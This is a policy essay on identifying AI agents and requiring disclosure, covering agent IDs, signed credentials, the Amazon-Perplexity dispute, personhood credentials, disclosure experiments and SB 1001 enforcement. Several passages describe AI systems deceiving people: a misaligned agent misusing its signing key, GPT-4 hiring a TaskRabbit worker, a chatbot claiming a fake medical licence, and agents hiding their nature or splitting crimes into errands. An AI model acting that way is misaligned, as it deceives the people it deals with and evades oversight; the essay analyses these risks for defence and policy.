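An agent identifier shows that an AI agent is involved in an exchange and, in some designs, which agent it is and whose. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, leaves designers to decide which of an agent's outputs should carry the identifier, who can see it and how precisely it identifies the agent. A web request could carry it in the header, which software reads and people normally don't see. For a bank transfer, the bank, the recipient or both might see it.

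*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea further by proposing an ID with a unique string that refers to one "instance" of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running copy of an agent. The ID also contains or links to information about that instance, such as the name of the deployer (here, the company that runs the system for users), records of earlier incidents, or the IDs of any agents that created it. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which lets an inspector look up the history of one particular plane.

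Identifying individual instances of a model matters because two copies of the same model can behave very differently. One may have a user with criminal plans, and an attacker may have hijacked the other. Both copies share a model name, and all of a user's agents may share one account, so neither the name nor the account is enough to identify an instance.

The links between IDs matter most in an investigation. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user starts an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, follow the links back to the original agent and find the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs would mainly save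 time. The user could also avoid IDs by choosing a deployer that does not issue them, unless the telephone company refuses to connect agents without one.

Not everyone needs to see everything in an agent's ID. A courier could see which shop wants a parcel moved, while the deployer withheld the name of the employee who set up the agent unless the authorities had a legal reason to ask for it.

### Signing a message to a courier

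An identifier is only text, so anyone can copy it. A digital signature lets the recipient check it. Suppose an agent working for Ferreira Furniture in Lisbon writes to a courier through an app: "Please collect a parcel from Rua Augusta 12 at 2 pm. €30."

A digital signature uses two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. If *m* is the message, the sender's software computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). The recipient's software then runs Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns "true" only if the signature matches both the message and the key. In practice, nobody can produce a matching signature without the private key.

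1. The firm that runs the agent generates both keys and keeps the private key in separate signing software.
2. An issuer, perhaps a business registry or a certification company, checks that the firm holds the private key and that Ferreira Furniture has authorised the agent. It then writes a credential containing the agent's identifier and public key, the names of the firm and the shop, what the agent may do (book couriers for up to €50, say) and an expiry date. The issuer signs the credential with its own private key.
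3. The signing software signs the message together with the courier's account number, the time and a number that it never uses again. It sends the courier's app the message, the signature and the credential.
4. The app already holds the public keys of issuers it trusts, and uses one to check the credential. It takes the agent's public key from the credential and checks the message. It also checks that the message is recent and meant for this courier, that the one-time number is new, and that €30 is within the agent's limit.
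5. The app looks up the credential in a list of cancelled ones that the issuer publishes. If a thief has stolen the key or the shop has dismissed the agent, the issuer adds the credential to the list, and apps reject it from then on.

If every check succeeds, the app can show the courier a line such as "AI agent, booking for Ferreira Furniture".

The procedure defends against the three attacks that Chan and colleagues describe. If someone changes €30 to €3 in transit, the signature no longer matches. If a fraudster forges a credential from the issuer, the check fails because the fraudster does not have the issuer's key. Copying the shop's genuine credential onto another message also fails, because the fraudster cannot sign that message with the agent's key.

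Revoking, or cancelling, a credential takes time to have an effect. If the app downloads the issuer's list of revoked credentials once a day, a thief may be able to use a stolen key for most of a day. The issuer could instead make each credential valid for only an hour, but the agent would then need 24 new ones a day and would stop working whenever the issuer's server failed.

A valid signature shows which key signed the message, but not whether the offer is honest. An issuer that checks carelessly could certify a fraudster's shell company, and Chan and colleagues leave open how a recipient should decide which issuers to trust.

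If a misaligned agent controls the private key, it can sign unauthorised messages that will pass every check, and the courier will trust them more than if there were no credentials at all. If separate software holds the key and signs only jobs that match the shop's orders, the agent has to send unauthorised requests unsigned, probably from another account. The courier is then safe only if a missing signature makes them suspicious.

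### Who would see the credential

Web Bot Auth is the design closest to becoming an internet standard. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an automated program signs its requests to a website. The website checks the signature using a public key from a directory at a known address. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works at Google. By September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, had adopted the text, but it was still a draft. The website's users can't see the signature. If an agent posted a job through a courier company's website, the company would know that an identified bot had posted it and could tell the courier.

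Web Bot Auth identifies the software making a request but may not reveal the customer behind it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Tobin South and colleagues, addresses this by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. A service would receive one token identifying the user, another identifying the agent, and a third in which the user authorises the agent to take specific actions. This could let a courier company check whom an agent is acting for, which the European Commission's guidelines ask agents to state, though the courier would still see only what the company chose to display.

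In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper for comment on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents. It is mainly about how organisations can use existing standards to identify agents and control what they can access. Such controls could protect an employee indirectly, for example if a payment system refused a request from an agent without the right permission. They would not help the employee recognise an agent posing as the finance director in a chat message.

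Payment companies want to know whether a customer authorised an agent to spend money. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses signed web requests to show merchants that an agent is approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, uses signed "mandates" that record what the customer allowed the agent to buy. Merchants and payment firms check these records, but a courier who receives €30 would probably see only the payment. The records could still help to trace the payer afterwards.

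The European Commission's guidelines suggest that agents could carry credentials in digital wallets. EU law requires every member state to offer people a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and the Commission proposed a wallet for businesses in November 2025. A shop could use a business wallet to prove who it is and vouch for its agent. But a machine-readable credential is not enough under the guidelines, so the courier's app would still have to show the result in words.

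| Design | Stage | Who checks it | What a person reading a text message sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Draft standard, September 2026 | Websites | Nothing |
| Delegation tokens (South and colleagues) | Research proposal, 2025 | Online services | Nothing, unless the service displays it |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Concept paper, February 2026 | An organisation's own systems | Nothing |
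| Visa's and Google's payment protocols | Announced in 2025 | Merchants and payment firms | Nothing |
| EU wallets for agents | Suggested in the 2026 guidelines | Software that can read the wallet | Nothing, unless the app displays it |

An ordinary text message has no field for this kind of credential, and phones do not check for one. A courier app could check the credential and display the result itself, but a volunteer who gets an email from a stranger would need their email service to do both.

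### The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon has argued in court since November 2025 that a shopping agent must disclose what it is. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. In its complaint, Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). Amazon also alleged that Perplexity disguised the assistant's activity as human browsing (The Fashion Law, *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*).

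Perplexity denied the claims and said users had a right to choose their AI. Perplexity attributes the lawsuit to Amazon's advertising business, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to look at the ads, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney provisionally barred the assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. She found that the assistant could have a customer's permission without having Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put her order on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. The court overturned the order on 4 August.

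The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's own computer, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the assistant was a tool and that the customer was accessing Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity. They rejected a similar claim under California law for the same reason.

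The court therefore did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the outcome might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. On 10 September the court rejected another request from Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

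Amazon then relied more on contract law in an amended complaint, which it filed on 21 September, a day after it began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's objections that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta has said Muse cannot see people's passwords.

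In the latest ruling, which became public on 1 December 2026, a federal judge in California narrowed the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Whether a shopping agent must identify itself to a website is still unsettled.

Amazon can deal with an unidentified agent much more easily than a courier can, because it can write terms of service, look for signs of automation and block the agent. But the dispute also shows why a company might not want its agent to carry an identifier, since a website that recognises an agent can refuse to serve it. A shop would have a similar reason if couriers turned down jobs from machines or charged more for them. Under a voluntary scheme, agents will tend to identify themselves only where doing so gets them better treatment.

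### Where a law could require identifiers

California's AB 410 did not provide for agent credentials or a register of agents. Utah's and Maine's laws require neither, and the European Commission's guidelines only suggest credentials. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests adding identifiers to existing duties to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

A legislature could also place the duty on the services that agents use. Chan and colleagues propose that governments could require certain important service providers, such as banks handling large transfers, to ask agents for IDs. They also say IDs would be especially useful for crowdwork platforms, telephone services and online messaging.

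Such a rule would work well for unwitting helpers. A regulator can find the company that runs a courier app, and that company has to deal with an agent's account even if the agent's owner is unknown or the agent is acting without permission. The company would also have a commercial reason to cooperate, since it loses workers if they do not trust the jobs on offer. It would have difficulty finding the agents that claim to be human customers.

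Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now, and would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with a cap on requests. A courier app, for example, might limit an unidentified account to two bookings a day. This would slow down a large fraud but would not stop an agent that needs only one parcel moved.

### Proving that a sender is human

Even if every honest agent signed its messages, a courier could not tell who had sent an unsigned one. It might come from a person, from an agent whose owner never applied for a credential, or from an agent that is hiding what it is. The courier could tell people from hidden agents only if people had credentials too.

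*Personhood Credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, proposes a credential for proving that its holder is a real person. An issuer, such as a government or a private organisation, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials, for instance by meeting them. The person stores the credential on a phone. When a website requests proof, the phone shows that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

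The design has two main requirements. Each issuer gives a person only one credential, so nobody can collect thousands from it. The person also appears under a different pseudonym on each website, and the websites and the issuer cannot link these pseudonyms even if they pool their records.

With both kinds of credential, a courier app could label each customer as an identified agent, a verified person or unknown. The "unknown" label would be of little use until most people had personhood credentials. If only 20 of every 100 human customers had one, the other 80 would be labeled unknown, along with every hidden agent, and a courier who refused all unknown customers would soon run out of work.

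The label "verified person" would also need careful wording, because "You are talking to a human" might be inaccurate. A personhood credential shows that a person has vouched for an account, but that person may let an AI write every message. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could also use their credentials to vouch for AI agents acting for them. The label could accurately say "A verified person is responsible for this account."

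Limiting each person to one credential is most useful against fraudsters who need many accounts. Someone flooding a forum with 1,000 fake members would have to recruit about 1,000 real people. An agent looking for a courier needs only one account, so a single borrowed credential would be enough.

### Privacy, exclusion and borrowed credentials

An agent that signs everything with an ID leaves a record of what its user does. Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of the agent's activities could reveal who the user is, even if the ID contains no name. Hackers could steal a deployer's list of which ID belongs to which customer, or a government could demand it. Companies could also track a long-lived ID from one service to another, as advertisers do with cookies, and try to influence the agent's purchases.

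Designers can reduce these risks by giving an agent a different identifier for each service and revealing only what the recipient needs. Someone looking for a cat-sitter could present a credential marked "private customer, identity checked" and withhold their name until the sitter accepted. Chan and colleagues, in their work on visibility, also want the amount of information collected to depend on how risky the activity is. Some privacy will still be lost, because tracing a harmful request to its principal requires someone to keep a record linking the two.

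Identifiers could also exclude people who run an agent on their own computer, since they have no deployer to issue an ID. If a platform required one, they would have to use a large company's agent or go without. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues free security certificates to websites, as a possible model. This would keep costs low, but an automatic certificate for an agent would prove little more than that its owner controls a particular key, so a courier dealing with the agent would still not know who the owner was.

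Personhood credentials raise a harder problem of access, because some people have no identity documents or suitable phone, or have good reason to fear the issuing authority. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers so that no single organisation can decide who counts as a person online. But with five issuers, one person could hold five credentials, which weakens the per-person limit that makes the credentials useful.

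Owners can also lend or sell credentials of either kind. Chan and colleagues expect people to hesitate before lending an agent's ID, since the borrower could ruin its reputation. That is plausible for a shop with ten years of good reviews, but much less so for someone who never uses their credential and needs $50. Thieves may also steal IDs, and an innocent business could then be blamed for fraud. Chan and colleagues therefore want everyone who can see an ID to be able to see if it has been compromised, and they do not want investigators to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

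An issuer could make personhood credentials harder to lend by requiring the holder to confirm each important step with a fingerprint or face scan. The lender would then have to be available every time. But an AI agent with money could hire someone to do that too, much as GPT-4 hired the TaskRabbit worker. That person might well think a human was paying them.

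## Measuring whether people act differently once told

Even if an AI tells a courier what it is and the courier believes it, the courier may still take the job. Researchers can measure how much the knowledge matters by choosing at random who learns that an AI is involved, then comparing what the two groups do. The effects found range from very large to none and seem to depend on what the AI asks the person to do.

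### Buying

The largest effect comes from telephone sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

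A chatbot that did not disclose it was a bot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7 percent. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and their calls were shorter. They thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent.

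The effect was weaker when the chatbot disclosed later in the call, which gives sellers a reason to delay for as long as the law allows. California's SB 1001 sets no time for disclosure, while the EU AI Act requires it by the first interaction. The effect was also weaker among customers who had used AI before. Many more people have used AI since 2019, so the same experiment might well find a smaller effect today.

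*Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* combined a field experiment on social media with a survey experiment and found that consumers responded better to advertisements when they knew ChatGPT had helped write them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the telephone result, because someone reading an advertisement doesn't have to rely on the AI to answer questions.

Debt collection is closer to giving an order. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied calls urging borrowers to repay overdue consumer loans and found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers. Having humans take over after six days closed much of the gap. A year later, borrowers the AI had called first had still repaid 1 percent less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to an AI may feel less binding. But the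 study compared AI callers with human callers, not disclosed AI with undisclosed AI, so the AI may simply have been worse at the job.

### Cooperating

*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does best when only the other cooperates. The researchers recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds with a person or a bot. They told about half of the players the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot and lied to the rest, so they could separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what players were told.

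The bot was better than people at keeping its partner cooperating, but only when the partner believed it was human. Disclosure reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which cancelled the bot's advantage. Players remained distrustful even after many rounds with a cooperative bot. The researchers told another 190 people that players tend to do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

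The label had no statistically significant effect in the first round, before anyone had seen their partner's choices, but it did in the second and third. An agent that asks a stranger for a single favour may only have the equivalent of a first round, so the 10-point average could overstate the effect of disclosure in that case.

Disclosure also had a downside for the people who received it. Players who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more, so many of those who held back because of the label probably earned less than they could have. Similarly, a courier who refuses every job from an AI would avoid dangerous work but also lose honest work.

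### Believing an argument

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some read that it was a human policy expert, and some saw no author named.

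The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by only 0.11 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). If the label reduced the effect, it probably did so by no more than about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the total. Disbelief cannot explain the result, because 94.6 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it. However, the label called the AI an expert, and a plainer one might have made people more sceptical. Also, few people had firm views on the policies.

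Other experiments have produced conflicting results. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people in one experiment judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. Asking people what they think of an AI may therefore be a poor way to predict whether they will follow its advice.

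A much larger experiment measured real donations but did not test disclosure. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI or a human. In the last of the four studies, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser.

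The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, or ask them to guess. Many may have guessed anyway, since in the first two studies the unrestricted AI answered in under a second with replies of almost 300 words. The donation result shows that an unlabeled AI can get people to give up a little money, but not how many would have refused if they had known it was an AI. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on donations, though an agent that needs someone's help only once would not need the effect to last.

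### Breaking a rule

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would cheat when an AI advised them to. They asked 1,817 participants to roll a die in private and report the result. Reporting a 1 was worth £0.50 and reporting a 6 was worth £3, although the researchers paid only a random tenth of participants. Honest reports would average 3.5, but participants who got no advice averaged 3.99, so some lied without being advised to.

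Other participants first read a short text encouraging honesty or dishonesty, written by a person or by GPT-J, an early open language model. The AI's advice to be dishonest raised the average to 4.62 among people who knew its source and 4.60 among people who did not. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect.

Leib and colleagues told the second group there was a 50 percent chance that an AI had written the advice, so this group was not unaware that an AI might be involved. The researchers feared that people who were told nothing would assume the author was human. Participants who knew that a person had written their dishonest advice are therefore a better stand-in for unwitting helpers. The paper's regression implies that they reported an average of about 4.59, almost the same as those who knew their advice came from an AI.

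Leib and colleagues think people use such advice to justify what they already want to do, and an AI's advice seems to work as well as a person's. If so, disclosure would do little to deter someone who suspects a well-paid errand is illegal and wants a reason to accept it.

### Why disclosure deters some people and not others

One possible explanation is that people have to rely on the AI more in some of these settings than in others. A customer on the phone depends on the seller's knowledge, and a player in the game depends on the partner's next move, so both have reason to hold back if they doubt the AI. By contrast, someone reading an argument about college sports can judge the argument itself, and someone with a die needs nothing more from the adviser.

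This explanation fits the four main experiments, but none of them varied the request while keeping everything else the same. Disclosure mattered in the two published in 2019, which involved a partner who responded to what people did. It did not matter in the two more recent ones, which used a single written text. The date or the form of contact might explain the difference just as well.

If the explanation is right, disclosure would affect some helpers more than others. A courier mainly worries about whether the customer will pay, and an app that holds the €30 until delivery removes most of that worry. A volunteer who tests code for a stranger gets little except the satisfaction of helping someone, and may lose interest on learning that no person is asking.

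An employee who releases a payment relies on the sender's authority. If the message carries the finance director's name, an AI label shows that the name is false, which should be far more alarming than learning that a salesperson is a chatbot. But if the company lets an AI send payment requests, the employee may see the label as routine. None of the four experiments tested a worker taking instructions from a manager, so they provide no figure for this case.

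The earlier illustration of the four conditions assumed that 30 percent of people who noticed and believed a disclosure would act differently. The experiments suggest the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 80 percent. If the other three figures stay the same, the rule would protect between 0 and about 27 of every 100 people.

Even if disclosure makes each person much more likely to refuse, an AI agent may still get the job done. Suppose 80 percent of couriers refuse once they know the customer is an AI, and the agent asks ten couriers who decide independently. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the agent has about an 89 percent chance of finding someone who accepts. Disclosure protects the couriers who don't want the job, but it usually doesn't prevent the delivery.

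### People who choose to work for AI agents

Sign-ups at RentAHuman, a marketplace that advertises jobs from AI agents, show that many people are at least open to such work. The site launched on 1 February 2026. By 11 March it had more than 590,000 registered workers, according to Becher's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026). JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) put sign-ups at more than 776,000 in July. Both figures depend on the company's own count.

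Far fewer people have done any work. Co-founder Patricia Tani told Becher that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs by March, less than one for every 100 people registered. This figure also comes from the company.

Independent counts of the jobs on offer are also low. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) retrieved every public job listing on 20 February and found 303, while the homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties" and 539,000 workers. There were therefore about 1,800 registered workers for each open listing. The bounty total probably counted every place for a worker that the site had ever offered, since one listing can hire several people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. That audit covered what the listings asked for but did not check whether anyone did the work.

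Signing up is weak evidence of willingness because it is free. JURIST's commentator, a lawyer, joined mostly out of curiosity. Others clearly did want work, including a Wired journalist who, according to Becher, cut his rate to $5 an hour and still heard nothing from the agents. The founder's profile in *RentAHuman*, a page by the company's investor Y Combinator, claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. If all of that came from the $9.99 subscription the site sells to workers, about 2,000 people were paying for a better chance of working for an AI. The page does not break the revenue down, so this is only a guess.

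Within a week of the launch, people were also posting jobs on the board meant for agents, as Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* reported. The site accepts listings from agents and from people using an ordinary web page, and it records which route each listing took. A worker there could easily mistake a human customer for an AI, the opposite of the TaskRabbit worker's error. Workers can't learn who posted a particular job from a general statement that a site is for AI agents.

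People who join RentAHuman have chosen to work for AIs, so their behaviour reveals little about how an ordinary courier or office worker would respond. But an AI agent looking for paid help can hire people who do not mind working for an AI. It can tell them honestly what it is and still hide a crime by splitting it into harmless errands, as in Krook's examples. JURIST's commentator imagines three workers who each record one detail of a person's daily routine without realising that they are helping a stalker.

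### What an unlabelled message implies

As the earlier example of labelled work requests showed, a disclosure rule also gives people more reason to trust messages without a label. How much more depends on the share of senders that are AIs (*a*) and the share of those AIs that disclose (*d*). The chance that an unlabelled sender is an AI is *a*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ad*). If 30 percent of senders are AIs and 90 percent of those AIs disclose, the chance is 0.03/0.73, or about 4 percent. The table gives the chance for several values of *a* and *d*.

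| Share of senders that are AIs | No AIs disclose | 50% disclose | 90% disclose | 99% disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 43% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

Better compliance could therefore make each hidden AI more believable, which was Jones Walker's objection to the EU's rules. That depends on what people assume when they see no label. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39 percent of the people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Being asked who wrote the message may have made them suspicious. Someone reading a message from a supposed colleague would probably be more trusting.

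A disclosure law could lead people to trust unlabelled senders more, and this extra trust could cancel out the benefit of the labels. In an invented example, 27 of 30 AI senders disclose that they are AIs, and the other three each make one harmful request. If people agree to 60 percent of unlabelled requests before the law and 80 percent after it, the hidden AIs succeed an average of 2.4 times instead of 1.8. Suppose also that two of the 27 AIs that disclose each make one harmful request, and that the label cuts their success rate from 60 to 30 percent. They succeed an average of 0.6 times instead of 1.2, which exactly offsets the increase. With these numbers, the law reduces harm overall only if more than two of the AIs that disclose make harmful requests.

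A courier app could limit the false reassurance by marking these customers as "unknown". The problem would also shrink if AIs sent most work requests. If 90 percent of senders were AIs and 90 percent of those disclosed it, almost half of the unlabelled senders would still be AIs, so a worker would have good reason to check before agreeing to anything unusual.

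## Detecting and penalising undisclosed AI

A hidden AI can take advantage of other senders' honesty only while it is unlikely to be caught. Suppose Dana, the agent that hired a courier in Oakland, never admits to being an AI. Before anyone pays a penalty, somebody has to notice, prove that an AI wrote the messages, find the company behind the account, prove its intent if the law requires it, and collect the money.

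### From a deceived courier to a penalty

Most cases probably end without a complaint. A courier who delivers the parcel and receives $30 has no reason to reread the messages. Even the volunteers in the week-long texting experiment mostly explained away their partner's odd replies.

A courier who suspects that a message came from an AI has only a screenshot, and the text alone rarely proves who wrote it. The courier app, the company and the model's developer hold the records that could prove it. The courier can ask for those records but, unlike a prosecutor, can't demand them.

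Investigators can also test a bot themselves. Pennsylvania did this before it sued Character.AI, a website where people chat with AI characters, in May 2026. Entrepreneur's *A Chatbot Claimed to Be a Licensed Psychiatrist* reports that a state investigator asked a character called Emilie whether it was licensed to practise medicine in Pennsylvania. It said yes and gave a made-up licence number. A test like this takes little effort and produces direct evidence, but the investigator knew where to find Emilie. To test Dana, an investigator would first have to suspect that one courier customer among thousands was an AI.

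The name on Dana's account is false, so the payment record is usually the best lead to the company. Proving intent under California's SB 1001 depends largely on the instructions the company gave the agent. If the company told the agent never to admit being an AI, that would show it meant to hide the fact, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that it intended to deceive the courier about the content of the message. If the instructions don't mention identity, the case may fail for lack of evidence of intent.

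Even an easily identified company may be unable to pay a penalty, and a state that wins one against a bankrupt company has to compete with its other creditors. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy proceedings of Character.AI's owner, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They were concerned that a buyer could reverse the business's voluntary limits on minors' use of its chatbots.

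### Who can bring a case in California

SB 1001 does not set a penalty or say who can sue. ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (early 2019), an article for business trial lawyers, predicts that courts would not let deceived people sue under it. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that a law gives private people a right to sue only if the legislature showed that it intended to create one. The court treated silence in the legislature's analyses as strong evidence against such a right, and the analyses of SB 1001 mention only the cost to the state's Department of Justice. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) also concludes that private people cannot sue under the law.

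Cases therefore have to be brought under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A business that breaks SB 1001 has acted unlawfully. The California Attorney General's *Civil fraud* lists the UCL's remedies as an injunction (a court order to stop) and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

Only public prosecutors can recover the penalty, according to the text of the law in Counsel Stack's *California § 17206*. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17204* lists who may sue for the public: the Attorney General, district attorneys, and some county and city lawyers, mainly in places with a city of more than 750,000 people. Oakland is smaller, so the courier's complaint would normally go to the Attorney General or the county's district attorney.

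The *California Code, Business and Professions Code*, as published by FindLaw, requires a private plaintiff to have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the unfair competition. A plaintiff who meets this test can ask for an injunction and the return of the money, but not damages or the civil penalty.

Few people who unknowingly help an AI could show the loss needed to sue. A courier who received the promised $30 has lost nothing, and a volunteer who spent an evening testing code has lost only time, which is probably not enough. If the company never paid the courier, the courier has lost money but must still show that the deception caused the loss. When an employee releases a payment to an undisclosed AI, the employer loses the money and would be the one to sue.

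ABTL points out that someone who can prove a violation of SB 1001 could usually sue for fraud or negligent misrepresentation anyway, since the only extra element they would have to prove is that they justifiably relied on the false statement. SB 1001 therefore adds little for people who have suffered a loss, and people without one have almost no way to sue.

A prosecutor might do better under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) than under SB 1001. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) notes that undisclosed bots can lead to claims under general consumer protection laws even where no statute requires disclosure. Under the UCL, a practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the business intended. That could cover a company whose agent hid that it was an AI without being told to. The prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that it matters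 to couriers whether a customer is a machine, and that the UCL protects couriers as well as customers.

### The enforcement record

Three web searches, for lawsuits, enforcement actions and court orders under SB 1001, found no case since the law took effect in 2019, and a news search for attorneys general suing over bots that pose as people found none either. The searches did not cover court dockets, so they could have missed a case that nobody reported. Even if there was one, operators are unlikely to worry much about a penalty they have never heard of anyone paying.

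The legislature did not expect much enforcement. An Assembly committee estimated that investigating and prosecuting violations would cost the Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars, which ABTL takes to mean less than one full-time lawyer a year. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) reports that the department expected no significant extra work from that bill either, although it would have covered many more bots. The same analysis puts the staff cost of an eight-hour day in court at about $10,500, more than four times the maximum UCL penalty for one violation. Prosecutors therefore have good reason to wait for a case involving thousands of messages.

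Attorneys general pursue AI companies mostly under older laws on consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising (PYMNTS, *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws*, 2026). Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under its Medical Practice Act. The company responded that it tells users on its website that the characters are not real people and that their words "should be treated as fiction" (PhillyVoice, *An AI chatbot posed as a licensed mental health provider*, 2026). That might have been a good defence under a law that required only a label.

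In November 2026 California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). The suit shows that the state is willing to take on a large AI company, so a shortage of lawyers may not be the main reason for the lack of bot cases. SB 1001's intent requirement and the small number of complaints could explain it just as well.

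### Other American laws

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent. In 2016 it settled with the operators of Ashley Madison, a dating site it accused of using fake profiles of women to attract paying men. In 2019 it settled with the owner of Devumi, which sold fake social media followers. In 2024 the makers of NGL, an anonymous messaging app, agreed to pay $5 million in a case partly about computer-generated messages made to look like they came from real people.

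A penalty may also bring in little money, as in the first two cases. The Ashley Madison settlement totalled $17.5 million for the FTC and the states, but the operators paid about $1.6 million because they could not afford the rest. Devumi's owner had to pay $250,000 of a $2.5 million judgment. All three cases were about protecting customers, so they are weak evidence of whether the FTC would act for a courier.

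An FTC rule from 2024 may be more useful to employees. It bans falsely posing as a business or its staff, with penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A company that used an agent to send payment requests in the name of another firm's finance director could break this rule even if the agent disclosed that it was an AI.

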